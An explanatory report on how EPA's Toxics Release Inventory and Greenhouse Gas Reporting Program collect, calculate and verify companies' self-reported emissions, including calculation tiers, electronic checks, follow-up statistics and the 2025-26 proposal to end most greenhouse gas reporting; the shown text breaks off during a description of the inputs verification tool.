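# Verification lessons from EPA's self-reported emissions and toxic release programs

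## The two EPA programs and what companies must report

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs two large programs in which companies report their own pollution. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public record of toxic chemical releases and waste, and industrial facilities have reported to it every year since 1988. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) has collected yearly figures on carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases from about 8,000 large facilities and suppliers since 2011. In both programs, the company works out, certifies and submits the numbers, and EPA checks them and publishes most of them. Neither program limits pollution, so a plant that truthfully reports a very large release still complies with the reporting rule.

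New laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) also rely on self-reporting by companies. The EPA programs have done so for long enough that researchers have compared the reports with outside evidence and learned something about which checks catch false reports.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. A smaller leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed in August 1985. Americans who lived beside chemical plants then had no general federal right to know what those plants stored or released. Congress gave them that right in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, and section 313 of the act created TRI.

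A facility must report if it belongs to a covered industry (manufacturing, metal mining, coal- and oil-fired power and several others), employs the equivalent of ten or more full-time workers, and exceeds a quantity threshold for at least one listed chemical. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical the facility manufactures or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in some other way, for example as a cleaning solvent. Chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things have much lower thresholds, such as 100 pounds for lead, 10 pounds for mercury and a tenth of a gram for dioxins. The list includes roughly 800 chemicals, and about 21,000 facilities file in a typical year.

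These thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a facility makes or uses, not how much it releases. A factory that uses 12,000 pounds of a listed solvent and captures all of it still has to file. An inspector can therefore often tell from purchase and production records whether a plant should have reported, without measuring emissions at the smokestack.

Each year, a facility must file a separate Form R for each chemical by July 1, covering the previous calendar year. It reports how much of the chemical went into the air, into water, onto land and off the site. Since the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, it also reports how much it recycled, burned for energy or treated. Facilities with small amounts of waste may instead file the shorter Form A, on which they certify that the quantities fall under a limit but give no release figures. The 1986 act requires EPA to publish the results in a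 computer database, where anyone can look up a single plant. A company may claim a chemical's identity as a trade secret, but it must still name the general class of chemical and report the quantities.

TRI's chemical list has grown recently. Under a December 2019 defense law, certain PFAS (long-lived fluorinated compounds) join the list automatically once EPA takes particular steps on them, and nine more joined for reporting year 2025. EPA can also relax the reporting requirements somewhat. In 2006 it let more facilities use the short form, but Congress reversed the change in 2009. The statute itself requires companies to report, so only Congress can remove that duty. The greenhouse gas program has a weaker legal basis.

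### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

The GHGRP began with the appropriations act for fiscal year 2008, which directed EPA to write a rule for "mandatory reporting of GHG emissions above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy" and set aside at least $3.5 million for the work, according to the text quoted in *GHG Reporting Rule Proposal* (2025), a critique by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (EELP). The following year's act added at least $6.5 million and a deadline of June 26, 2009. EPA published the final rule four months late, on October 30, 2009, and the first reports, for 2010, were due in September 2011. EPA cited section 114 of the Clean Air Act, a general power to demand information from polluters, as its legal authority instead of either spending act, and the program's survival now depends partly on that choice.

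There are three main ways into the program, which EPA's *What is the GHGRP?* sets out:

- A facility reports if its covered sources emit more than 25,000 metric tons (tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, a unit that converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.
- A supplier reports if its products would release more than 25,000 tonnes once somebody burned or released them.
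- An underground injection site reports if it receives 25,000 tonnes or more of carbon dioxide.

Some kinds of facility must report whatever their size. Fuel suppliers must also report, because most fuel is burned in places too small and numerous to report themselves, such as cars and household furnaces. Facilities that emit directly account for about 3 billion tonnes a year, around half of US emissions. With suppliers included, EPA puts coverage at 85 to 90 percent. A gas company and the power plant it supplies can both report the same tonne, so adding the two sets of figures together would count some emissions twice.

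The program leaves out agriculture, most smaller sources, emissions from purchased electricity, and forests and other sinks that absorb carbon. The 2009 rule has a category for manure, but Congress has barred EPA from spending money to collect those reports, and EPA has never collected them.

EPA's introductory page still lists 41 reporting categories, while its newer rules list 47. The difference probably comes from an April 2024 expansion, which added new source categories starting in reporting year 2025, according to EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*. No reports under those additions have come due yet.

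Reports normally arrive by March 31 and cover the previous calendar year. The reporter self-certifies by signing a statement that the report is true, accurate and complete. EPA then verifies the data itself and does not require a check by an outside firm, as its *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) Implementation* (2023) explains. In the fall, EPA posts the results in FLIGHT, a searchable public tool that shows emissions by facility, state, gas and industry. EPA withholds confidential business information. It decides through rulemaking which types of data are confidential, because case-by-case rulings for thousands of reporters would delay publication.

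### The proposal to end most greenhouse gas reporting

In September 2025 EPA proposed ending most greenhouse gas reporting. *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) would permanently remove 46 of the program's 47 source categories, starting with reports for 2025. The remaining category, petroleum and natural gas systems, would permanently lose its local gas distribution segment, and its other segments would stop reporting until 2034. No company would have to file a report under the program for any year from 2025 through 2033.

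Oil and gas is treated separately because the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act created a charge on the industry's excess methane, to be calculated from GHGRP reports. In March 2025 Congress struck down EPA's rule for collecting the charge, and in July it postponed the charge to 2034. EPA now argues that the industry is not required to report before then.

For everyone else, the argument is about section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which lets EPA collect information to write certain plans and standards, find violations, or carry out the Act's other provisions. EPA now reads the section as requiring a closer link between a permanent yearly report and one of these purposes, and says it has not used most of the data for any of them since 2011. It concedes that this departs from its earlier reading. Its fallback argument is that the power is discretionary and the Administrator no longer thinks the information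 is necessary.

The spending acts are a difficulty for EPA because Congress plainly asked for a reporting program covering the whole economy. But the passages EPA quotes require it to write a rule and begin implementation, and do not specify how long the rule must last. A court could rule either way.

EPA's other argument is about cost and benefit. It estimates that reporting costs $303 million a year, or about $37,000 for each of roughly 8,200 reporters. In its announcement, EPA (2025) promised savings of up to $2.4 billion, or about eight years of reporting at that rate, and asserted that the program "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment". Its main support for this claim is that it has built few regulations on the data, which is a much narrower point. Other people use the data too. On its introductory page, last updated four weeks before the announcement,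 EPA recommends the figures to businesses that want to waste less energy and to communities looking for high emitters nearby. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, adds that EPA used the reports to compile the world's most complete greenhouse gas inventory. Whether any of this reduces emissions is an empirical question that counting EPA's own regulations can't answer.

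Businesses that bear the cost of reporting asked EPA to keep the program in whole or in part, because the data help them meet foreign legal requirements and show that American products have low carbon intensity, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026). Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, urged EPA to withdraw the proposal, citing investment in carbon capture and the competitiveness of US energy exports. The oil and gas industry wants to save the federal system but weaken its methane reporting, according to Otchere's *Inside the struggle to dismantle America’s greenhouse gas data* (2026).

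EPA has twice postponed the deadline for reports covering 2025, which were originally due on March 31, 2026. It first proposed June 10, then chose October 30 in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) that February. In the same rule, EPA forecast a final decision on the program by July, but July passed without one. According to EPA (2026), the agency issued an interim final rule on October 8 that moved the deadline to March 10, 2027; the National Law Review dates the rule October 14. EPA said it needed more time to consider over 50,000 public comments and could not get its electronic filing tool ready for October.

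EPA made this second change before taking public comment, relying on a "good cause" exception in administrative law, and then opened a 45-day comment period. On October 22, 2026, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project challenged the extension in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. EPA had still not finalized the repeal, and its Administrator, Lee Zeldin, reportedly indicated that month that the agency had not settled even the preliminary scope of a final rule. The existing duty to report therefore stands. Reports for 2026 remain due on March 31, 2027, three weeks after those for 2025.

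Even if the program survives, the delay will probably push publication of the 2025 data from the fall of 2026 to October 2027 or later, because EPA usually publishes seven or eight months after the reporting deadline. The delay also affects state programs, at least nine of which draw on the federal rule in some way. Colorado, which had relied on EPA's filing tool, kept its own October 2 deadline and produced its own workbooks and form.

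### Four ways a report can fail

A regulator that depends on self-reporting has to worry about materially wrong figures and missing required reports. Both count as misreporting here, whatever the cause. There are four possible causes, and which one is involved matters a great deal when choosing a check.

An **honest error** occurs when, for example, an engineer enters pounds where the form asks for tons, or pastes in last year's fuel figure. Because nobody is trying to hide the mistake, it often looks strange, such as a number about 2,000 times too large. Software can catch many of these errors by comparing the figure with the plant's earlier reports and with those of similar plants, and a polite query is usually enough to get a correction.

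The software cannot check a facility that fails to file, because there is no report to examine. Facilities decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them, and in the GHGRP that decision often depends on their own emissions estimate, which may be wrong. A plant that emits 30,000 tonnes but estimates 24,000 may not report at all. To find it, EPA needs a list of likely reporters from another source, such as permits or industry directories, and someone to compare that list with the reports.

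People who deliberately falsify a figure will probably choose a plausible one. If last year's figure was 41,000 tonnes, they might report 40,000, which would pass a range check designed to catch errors such as misplaced decimals. Detecting the lie requires evidence that they don't control or can't easily fake, such as fuel invoices, instrument logs, an unannounced visit, or an employee who talks. To deter them, the penalty must outweigh the gain.

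EPA generally lets GHGRP reporters choose among several permitted methods for calculating emissions. They can switch methods from year to year, or even within a year, if they meet the conditions for each one. A plant can therefore always pick the method that gives the lowest figure without lying or breaking a rule. If thousands of plants do this, the reported national total drifts downward.

**A biased method** is the hardest source of error to see from inside the system, because everyone has followed the rule honestly. Suppose the rule tells a gas company to count its valves and multiply by a standard leak rate, but that rate misses the rare valve stuck wide open. Even if the company counts and multiplies correctly, its total will be too low. An auditor who compared the report with the rule would pass it.

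Congress was worried about something like this in 2022, when it ordered EPA to revise the oil and gas rules so that reports would rest on empirical data and reflect total methane emissions. EPA issued a rule in May 2024 that addressed gaps in what companies reported and changed some of the calculation methods. Fining the companies would not have helped, since they had done the calculations the old rule required. Finding and correcting this kind of bias requires measuring the gas and rewriting the formula.

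## Rules on how emissions are measured or estimated

The GHGRP specifies how companies calculate their emissions, while TRI mostly lets them choose the method. This is the biggest design difference between the two programs. An outsider who has the inputs to a GHGRP figure can repeat the calculation, but for a TRI figure they first have to find out how the company arrived at it.

Both programs let most companies estimate their emissions instead of measuring them at the smokestack. Companies usually take something easier to measure, such as the amount of fuel they bought, and multiply it by an emission factor, a standard estimate of how much is emitted per unit. For example, EPA's default figures imply that burning a gallon of ordinary heating oil (No. 2) produces about 10.2 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned a million gallons would report about 10,200 tonnes.

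### Different formulas for different sources

The GHGRP has separate methods for each source category, and EPA's *Emission Calculation Methodologies* (2017) explains that they depend partly on a facility's layout. A cement plant releases most of its carbon dioxide through one or a few stacks, so it is practical to measure the gas there. A gas distribution network leaks from many small points spread over a large area, so it needs a different approach.

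Some facilities use a mass balance to estimate emissions from chemical processes. They measure the carbon that enters in raw materials, subtract the carbon that leaves in products, and assume the rest escaped as carbon dioxide. If 100,000 tonnes of carbon enter a plant and 90,000 leave in its products, the remaining 10,000 tonnes would make about 36,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, because each tonne of carbon combines with oxygen to form 44/12 tonnes of the gas. The method is sensible, but it can turn a small measurement error into a large one. In this example, overstating the carbon in the products by 1 percent would lower the plant's reported emissions by 9 percent.

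Other facilities develop their own emission factors, either by analyzing their raw materials or by testing the stack periodically, perhaps once a year. A stack test gives the emissions per unit of production during the test, and the facility applies that ratio to the whole year. The accuracy of the result depends on whether the plant runs the same way on other days.

Estimating emissions is easier for fuel suppliers. Their ordinary business records generally show the quantities they sold, which they can multiply by a default factor or a measured carbon content. Their customers have records of the same sales, so an investigator could compare the two.

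### The four tiers for burning fuel

Subpart C of the rule covers boilers, turbines, furnaces and other fixed equipment that burns fuel. The government's online edition of the regulations sets out four calculation methods, or tiers, in eCFR's *General Stationary Fuel Combustion Sources*. The first two tiers normally use this formula:

tonnes of CO2 = 0.001 × fuel burned × heat content × emission factor

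For natural gas, the company enters the fuel in standard cubic feet. The heat content is in million British thermal units (mmBtu) per cubic foot, the emission factor is in kilograms of carbon dioxide per mmBtu, and the 0.001 converts kilograms to tonnes.

Under the rule as it stood in July 2026, a Tier 1 calculation for gas uses a default heat content of 0.001026 mmBtu per cubic foot and a default emission factor of 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per mmBtu. For a plant that burns a billion cubic feet in a year, this gives 1,026,000 mmBtu of heat and about 54,440 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

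Suppose the plant has its gas tested and the average heat content is 0.00105. Under Tier 2, it uses this measured value with the same emission factor, and the estimate rises by about 1,270 tonnes, or 2.3 percent, to 55,713 tonnes, though the plant burned the same gas in the same boiler. The Tier 2 estimate is probably more accurate, provided the samples were representative.

| Tier | What the company measures or looks up in its records | What it takes from the rule |
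|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fuel quantity | Heat content and emission factor |
| 2 | Fuel quantity and heat content | Emission factor |
| 3 | Fuel quantity and carbon content | Conversion constants |
| 4 | Carbon dioxide concentration and gas flow in the stack, every hour | Conversion constants |

Tier 2 replaces the default heat content with a measured value but keeps the default emission factor. For coal, this works because measuring the heat content captures most of the variation in carbon dioxide per ton. The rule's default heat content ranges from 14.21 mmBtu per ton for lignite to 25.09 for anthracite, a difference of 77 percent. The default emission factors, which give the carbon dioxide per unit of heat, differ by only about 11 percent across the same range of coals.

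Under Tier 3, the company measures the fuel's carbon content instead of using an emission factor. For coal, the company multiplies the tons burned by the carbon content, by 44/12, and by 0.91 to convert short tons to metric tons. For liquids and gases, it must also measure the volume of fuel burned, normally with a flow meter, instead of relying on general company records.

Companies don't have to test uniform fuels very often. They have to sample natural gas twice a year, at least four months apart. They have to sample each lot of coal, but can treat a month's deliveries of the same type from the same source as one lot. Waste gases from industrial processes vary more, so under Tier 3 companies test them weekly, or daily if they already have an instrument on the line. The company or its fuel supplier may take and analyze the samples, and the rule does not require an independent laboratory.

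### Who has to use which tier

The main dividing line is whether a unit can burn more than 250 mmBtu of fuel an hour. A gas boiler of that size, running at full power all year, would emit about 116,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Units at or below the size threshold can generally use Tier 1 for any fuel with default values in the rule. Larger units can use Tier 2 for natural gas or light (distillate) oil, but generally have to use Tier 3 for coal or heavy oil unless Tier 4 applies. They can still use Tier 1 for listed biomass fuels, such as wood. They can also use it for a listed fuel that supplies less than 10 percent of a unit's heat, as long as Tier 4 isn't mandatory.

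Another exception lets a unit of any size use Tier 1 for natural gas if its gas bills are in therms or mmBtu. This is still fairly rigorous because those are units of heat, so the bill already accounts for how much heat a given volume of the gas produces. The company only has to multiply by the emission factor.

Companies may always choose a higher tier, even for just one of several fuels, which leaves room to pick the method that gives the lower figure. For a small boiler that burns 50,000 short tons of bituminous coal a year, the Tier 1 defaults give about 116,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Tier 3 gives about 108,400 tonnes if the coal is 65 percent carbon and about 125,100 if it is 75 percent carbon. A company that wanted a low figure would measure the carbon in the first coal and use the defaults for the second.

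The rule closes part of this gap. A company generally has to use Tier 2 instead of Tier 1 if it already tests its fuel's heat content at the required frequency or gets such results from its supplier. But it may still choose to go without regular test results.

### Continuous monitoring

Tier 4 relies on continuous emissions monitoring. While the unit runs, one instrument in the smokestack measures the concentration of carbon dioxide and another measures the flow of gas. For each hour, the company multiplies the percentage of carbon dioxide by the flow in cubic feet per hour and by 0.000000518 to get tonnes of carbon dioxide per hour. If the gas is 12 percent carbon dioxide and flows at 20 million cubic feet an hour, the stack emits about 124 tonnes an hour. The company then adds up the emissions from every hour the unit ran.

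A large unit must use Tier 4 if it meets six conditions:

- It can burn more than 250 mmBtu an hour or, if it burns municipal waste, more than 600 tons a day.
- Its main fuel is coal, another solid fossil fuel, or municipal waste.
- It has run for more than 1,000 hours in some year since 2005.
- A regulation or its operating permit already requires continuous monitors.
- Its certified monitors include a gas monitor of any kind or a flow monitor.
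- Those monitors must undergo regular quality tests.

The last three conditions mean that EPA mostly built on monitoring that other rules already required. A coal boiler with a certified sulfur dioxide monitor may have to add instruments for carbon dioxide and flow, while a similar boiler with no monitors can stay on Tier 3. Smaller units have to use Tier 4 only if they already have both instruments it needs and meet similar conditions. Many large power plants fall under a separate part of the rule, which uses the carbon dioxide data they already report to EPA under the Acid Rain Program.

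Continuous monitors can also be inaccurate. If a flow monitor reads 5 percent low all year, the annual emissions total will be 5 percent low. The rule therefore requires ongoing checks and lets companies follow one of several existing federal or state procedures. Under one of these, the company checks the instruments for drift every day, tests the carbon dioxide monitor with gas of a known concentration in three of the four quarters each year, and compares the whole system with a separate reference test once a year.

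Continuous monitoring is generally considered the most accurate method for mixed fuels such as municipal waste, according to EPA's *Calculating CO2 Emissions from Combustion* (2024). But default values, which are averages of fuel samples from around the country, often give very accurate results for uniform fuels such as pipeline gas. That seems right, because the CO2 released by burning pipeline gas is predictable, so an expensive monitor might be no more accurate than a calculation based on a good gas bill. Stack monitors also can't measure leaks that don't pass through the stack.

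### Missing data, temporary methods and changes of method

When an instrument breaks or someone forgets to take a sample, the company must estimate the missing value rather than leave a blank or enter zero. For heat content or carbon content, it uses the average of the valid results immediately before and after the gap. If its coal was 62 percent carbon in March and 66 percent in May, it would enter 64 percent for April. For fuel quantities, gas flows or carbon dioxide concentrations, it makes its best estimate from other evidence, such as how much steam or electricity the unit produced, and records how it made the estimate.

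These substitutes are roughly neutral, so a company faces little penalty for losing data. A plant manager who knew that April's coal was unusually rich in carbon might prefer to miss the sample. Plants in the Acid Rain Program follow stricter procedures, under which the substitute values generally rise as a monitor becomes less reliable, so the plants have a reason to fix it.

EPA can at least see how much companies substitute values for missing data. eCFR's *General Provision*, which applies to all reporters, requires companies to list each item for which they used a missing-data procedure and for how many hours. They must also keep a record of the cause of each gap and how they repaired the equipment.

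A company must also treat a flow meter's readings as missing if the meter fails its calibration test, from the hour of the failed test until the meter passes. If the meter had been drifting for months, the earlier readings stay in the report unless the company or EPA concludes that they caused a substantive error. Where the rule requires calibration, most meters may be off by no more than 5 percent at each point tested. That limit is not very strict, since it is about twice the difference between Tier 1 and Tier 2 in the natural gas example. A gas company's billing meter is exempt from the calibration requirement if the gas company and the customer have no common owner.

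In the program's early years, many companies didn't yet have the equipment the rule required, so EPA allowed substitutes, which its *Best Available Monitoring Methods (BAMM)* (2018) describes. A company still had to use the prescribed equation, but it could get the inputs from other sources, such as supplier data, engineering calculations or an existing meter less accurate than the rule required. If one production line had no data, the company could use data from a very similar line.

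For most of the first group of source categories, this allowance lasted automatically from January through March 2010, and EPA could extend it to the end of that year. Refineries, petrochemical plants and hydrogen plants could get yearly extensions until the end of 2015, because installing a meter might mean shutting down equipment that normally runs nonstop. Oil and gas companies had an automatic allowance for many sources throughout 2011, and got new allowances in 2015 and 2016 for certain other sources. By reporting year 2017, no facility had approval to use these methods. The rule still gives a short allowance to companies that enter the program because EPA has changed the official warming effect of a gas. Small changes in a facility's reported emissions during the early years deserve some caution, since a new meter could have produced them.

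Switching between permitted methods can have the same effect. The rule requires a written explanation of why a switch during the year was necessary, but it has no such general requirement for a switch at the start of a new year. If the plant in the natural gas example moved from Tier 1 to Tier 2, its reported emissions would rise by 2.3 percent even if it burned no more gas. The reverse switch would make its emissions appear to fall. But combustion reports state the tier used for each fuel and the dates the company started and stopped using that tier, so a careful analyst can find the switch.

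### Reasonable estimates in the Toxics Release Inventory

For TRI, the 1986 act lets a facility use data it already collects under other laws, including monitoring data. If such data aren't readily available, the facility can make a reasonable estimate. The act does not require any monitoring or measurement beyond what other laws require.

Texas has the same terms in its own law on the toxic release form, in the *Use of Available Data* provision of the Health & Safety Code. Both the Texas provision and the federal act also require facilities to use common units "to ensure consistency". All facilities therefore report in pounds (or grams, for dioxins), but they can determine the amounts in different ways.

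This makes sense partly because factories use the listed chemicals for many purposes, from plating metal to cleaning machinery, and EPA could hardly write an equation for every combination of chemical and use. Many of the facilities are also small. A plant with twelve workers might easily add up its solvent purchases but be unable to pay for instruments on every vent.

Instead of prescribing a method, EPA asks the facility to say which kind it used. For each release on the full form, the facility enters a code for the basis of its estimate:

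- **M1**: continuous monitoring or measurement
- **M2**: periodic or random monitoring or measurement
- **C**: a mass balance calculation
- **E1**: published emission factors
- **E2**: emission factors specific to the site
- **O**: other approaches, such as engineering calculations or judgment

Suppose a factory uses 100,000 pounds of toluene as a cleaning solvent and ships 80,000 pounds away as liquid waste. A mass balance suggests that the other 20,000 pounds evaporated, and the factory would report that figure with code C. A published emission factor might give 15,000 pounds, and a day of measurements at the vents, scaled up to a year, might give 17,000. The factory could reasonably defend any of the three figures.

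The code is only a rough guide to how reliable the number is. M2 could mean weekly tests or a single test, and O could mean anything from a detailed calculation to an experienced guess. When a facility combines several methods, it enters the code for the one behind the largest share of the release, so a figure marked M1 may be partly an estimate. The form doesn't include the calculation, which the facility keeps in its own files for three years. For most chemicals, a facility releasing less than 1,000 pounds can report a range, such as 11 to 499 pounds, instead of a number.

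A facility can change its method from one year to the next in TRI as well. If the toluene user switched from the mass balance to the published factor, its reported release would fall by a quarter even if its actual emissions stayed the same. The code would change from C to E1, which is a useful clue, but a switch between published factors would not show on the form.

### What a prescribed method can't fix

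A prescribed method makes reports easier to compare. Two plants that burn the same amount of gas and use the same tier and default values will report the same emissions. If two similar plants report different releases to TRI, the difference may come from the plants themselves or only from their engineers' assumptions.

Prescribing the method also makes the calculation repeatable. If the plant that burned a billion cubic feet of gas reported 45,440 tonnes under Tier 1, anyone with its gas bill could show that the figure was 9,000 tonnes too low. Even when a company keeps its fuel figures out of the report, EPA's inputs verification tool can redo the arithmetic. A dishonest company therefore has to falsify an input, such as the amount of gas it bought, and someone else may have a record of the true amount. Under TRI, it can choose a favorable assumption instead, and EPA would have to show that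 the estimate was unreasonable.

A plant can follow the formula and still report inaccurate emissions. These errors mostly cancel out in the national total if actual emission rates at different plants scatter evenly around the default factor, but a default that is 5 percent too low on average will make the total too low.

The rankings and trends might still be right if the error were the same everywhere and every year, but that is unlikely with a leak factor. A formula that multiplies the number of valves by a standard leak rate gives the same answer for a well-maintained site as for a neglected one with the same number of valves. Reported emissions therefore stay the same whether a company fixes its leaks or lets them grow, even if it reports honestly. Field measurements have found that some of the factors for oil and gas are badly biased.

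EPA has corrected one such factor for natural gas engines. Subpart C's general default assumes that burning one mmBtu of natural gas releases one gram of methane. That may be reasonable for a boiler, but some engines let a lot of unburned gas through to the exhaust. In May 2024 EPA stopped oil and gas facilities from using this default for gas-fired piston engines and turbines. They now have to use a performance test, the manufacturer's data, or a default for that type of engine. Before the change, a company could apply the general default correctly and still leave most of an engine's methane out of its report.

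## Electronic checks before and after a report is filed

Because the GHGRP tells companies which formulas to use, EPA can check much of each report by computer. Software can test whether a figure follows from the rest of the report and whether it resembles figures from similar plants, so EPA's staff can concentrate on the reports that look wrong. This is a cheap way to run a program. EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (Renewal)*, a statement justifying the paperwork, puts the agency's own costs at about $9.9 million a year, or roughly $1,200 per reporter, which is too little to pay for many site visits.

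### From data entry to signature

Each facility appoints a designated representative to certify its report, but other people may enter the data. About 10 percent of reporters upload a file in a standard format. The rest use the web forms and spreadsheets in e-GGRT, EPA's online filing tool, according to EPA's *Electronic Greenhouse Gas Reporting Tool (e-GGRT) Training Webinar* (2025).

When the engineer at the plant that burned a billion cubic feet of natural gas opens this year's report, e-GGRT has already copied in last year's boilers and fuels, so it is harder to forget one. A panel shows the emissions total as the engineer types. The tool also applies the current conversion from each gas to carbon dioxide equivalent. For 2024, EPA raised the value for methane from 25 to 28, so the same leak counted for 12 percent more than the year before, and companies that do their own calculations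 have to remember the change.

If the engineer leaves out something e-GGRT requires to continue, the page won't save. If a value falls outside the expected range, a warning appears, but the plant can still submit the report. More serious problems, usually missing items or impossible values, bring up a stop sign and block submission. A reporter who thinks the block is a mistake can ask EPA's help desk to let the report through, according to EPA's *Subpart Validation Report*.

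Some checks compare different parts of the report, or this year's report with last year's, so they can run only when the report is complete. The engineer sees those results after e-GGRT assembles the report for submission, and can then comment on each remaining warning. Comments are optional, but EPA advises reporters that a good one may prevent a later query.

EPA's *Report Verification* compares the early checks to tax software that points out likely mistakes before the taxpayer files. These checks probably work well for honest mistakes, which are easiest to fix while the engineer still has the fuel records at hand. But a dishonest reporter could use the same feedback to lower a figure until a warning appeared and then raise it slightly. EPA runs many of its checks only after submission, which limits this trick, although its stated reason is that those checks are too complex to run earlier.

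The representative then certifies the report and signs it electronically. The signature makes a named person answerable for lying, but it does little to catch mistakes, because someone who has confused pounds with tons will sign in good faith. According to an internal EPA memo, *Evaluation of Alternative Verification Approaches For Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule Subparts* (Grogan-McCulloch, 2013), EPA found thousands of potential errors in the certified reports for 2010 and 2011. Grogan-McCulloch concluded that self-certification would not be enough without EPA's own checks.

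### Five kinds of check after filing

EPA runs five kinds of electronic checks on reports after they arrive. Some apply to every report, and others only to a particular industry.

| Check | What EPA compares | Example of a report it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A value with the limits EPA expects | A boiler that ran for 9,000 hours, although even a leap year has only 8,784 |
| Statistical | One facility with all similar facilities | A plant reporting 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product when the others report 0.8 to 1.0 |
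| Algorithm | Related figures in the same report | Quarterly figures that add up to 900, next to an annual total of 1,000 |
| Outside data | The report with data from outside the GHGRP | A power plant that reported burning much more coal to the Department of Energy |
| Year-to-year | The same item in different years | Fuel use that rises tenfold in a year |

The limit on operating hours, the quarterly totals and the Department of Energy data are EPA's own examples. The other details are made up for illustration.

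The range and algorithm checks are best at catching typing mistakes and bad arithmetic. The statistical check can catch subtler mistakes, such as using the wrong units for years, because the plant's figures will differ from its competitors'. It won't catch an error that the whole industry shares, such as a leak factor that is too low.

A year-to-year check mostly catches an error in the first year it appears. If a plant overstates its emissions tenfold in both 2022 and 2023, the second report matches the first. If it corrects the mistake in 2024, the correct figure will look suspicious.

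The outside data check is the only one of the five that uses information from beyond the program. That information often comes from the same company's reports to a different agency, so the check is weaker than outside measurement. It still makes lying harder, because a company that understates its coal use to EPA must also understate it to the Department of Energy to avoid a mismatch.

EPA staff then review each flagged item to find the cause, and write to the facility if they think there may be an error. The first queries usually go out in early May, about five weeks after the normal deadline. The facility has 45 days to send a corrected report or show that there was no substantive error. EPA defines a substantive error as one that affects the quantity of emissions reported or prevents EPA from validating or verifying the data. The 45 days include time spent waiting for EPA to reply, so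 a facility with an unresolved question has to request a 30-day extension before the 45 days end. Most queries should therefore end by June or July, in time for publication in the fall.

A facility that discovers a mistake in its report must resubmit it, and members of the public can tell EPA about errors in the published data, according to EPA's *Q683. What do I do if I see an error*. EPA updates the published figures as corrections arrive, so two researchers who download the same year's data at different times may get different totals.

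These checks need staff as well as software. In August 2025, EPA's *GHGRP Methodology and Verification* still stated that the agency checked every report electronically. But according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), EPA has lost nearly a quarter of its workforce since January 2025 and has overhauled the office that runs the GHGRP. If the current deadlines hold, staff will also have to work through two years of warnings at once, and the 2026 reports will arrive before anyone has had time to correct the 2025 figures used in the year-to-year check.

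### What the follow-up counts can and can't prove

Grogan-McCulloch reports that for 2010, the program's first reporting year, EPA wrote about 1,400 electronic checks and followed up with about 2,360 of roughly 6,700 facilities, or 35 percent. For 2011, it added about 1,000 checks for source categories that had already reported once and about 1,300 for new ones, bringing the total to 3,700. It followed up with about 3,440 facilities that year, which is 43 or 44 percent depending on which of the memo's two totals for reporters is used, 8,000 or 7,900.

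EPA had more than twice as many checks in 2011, and many of the facilities were reporting for the first time, so the increase doesn't mean that the reports got worse. EPA doesn't seem to have published similar counts for later years, so it is hard to say whether companies made fewer mistakes as they gained experience.

A follow-up rate also differs from an error rate, because EPA contacts a facility when a figure looks odd, and the facility can reply that the figure is correct. For example, a plant that shut down for six months to replace a furnace should report a large drop in emissions. Grogan-McCulloch mentions "numerous corrected reports" but doesn't give a number or estimate how many tonnes the corrections added or removed.

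Very different error rates could have led EPA to query 3,440 facilities. Suppose that 700 of the 8,000 reports for 2011 had contained material errors and the checks had caught 600 of them. The other 2,840 queries would have been false alarms, and EPA could have been fairly confident in the data once the corrections were in. If instead 5,000 reports had contained material errors and the checks had caught 3,000 of them, only 440 queries would have been false alarms, but 2,000 bad reports would have gone undetected.

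EPA would have to choose reports at random, including some that passed every check, and compare them with the facilities' own records to find out which case is closer to the truth. The follow-up counts show that EPA reads the reports and questions many of them, which gives companies a reason to be careful. They also support Grogan-McCulloch's argument against relying on signatures alone. But they provide very little evidence of how accurate the reports that EPA didn't query are.

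### Checking figures that EPA doesn't keep

Companies don't want to disclose some of the figures that are most useful for checking their reports. For example, an input to a chemical plant's emissions formula might be its monthly production, which competitors would like to see. The Clean Air Act doesn't let companies keep emission data confidential, and in July 2010 EPA proposed to treat these inputs as emission data. Companies objected because this could have made the inputs public.

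EPA postponed reporting of the inputs while it looked for a solution. It considered whether each input was already public, and whether disclosure would seriously harm the company's competitive position. For inputs that were both secret and sensitive, it looked for a different formula that didn't need them, and then for a way to verify the emissions without collecting them. This led EPA to create the inputs verification tool in its *Revisions to Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements, and Confidentiality Determinations* (2014).

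The 2014 rule removed 378 sensitive inputs, spread over 23 parts of the regulation, from the annual report. Companies have to enter 324 of them into the tool instead. EPA decided it didn't need the other 54, mostly because they duplicated other information. Another 151 inputs raised no disclosure concerns, so companies report those normally. Many companies that burn fuel can also report their inputs openly if they give up the right to claim confidentiality. A company that measures a gas with continuous monitors doesn't need the tool for that gas, because it isn't using a formula with sensitive inputs.

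If the gas plant uses the tool, the process works like this:

1. The engineer enters the sensitive inputs, such as the billion cubic feet of gas, into web forms inside e-GGRT.
2. The tool applies the prescribed formula, gets 54,440 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and puts the result into the annual report.
3. It checks that the inputs are complete, that they fall within expected ranges, and that they fit the other figures in the report. For a petrochemical plant, it can compare the secret monthly production figures with the annual production that the plant reports.
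4. If a warning appears, the engineer can correct the input or explain why it is right.
5. The engineer saves a file of the inputs on the company's own computer. As EPA's *About the Inputs Verifier Tool* explains, e-GGRT keeps only the emissions results and a summary of the checks.
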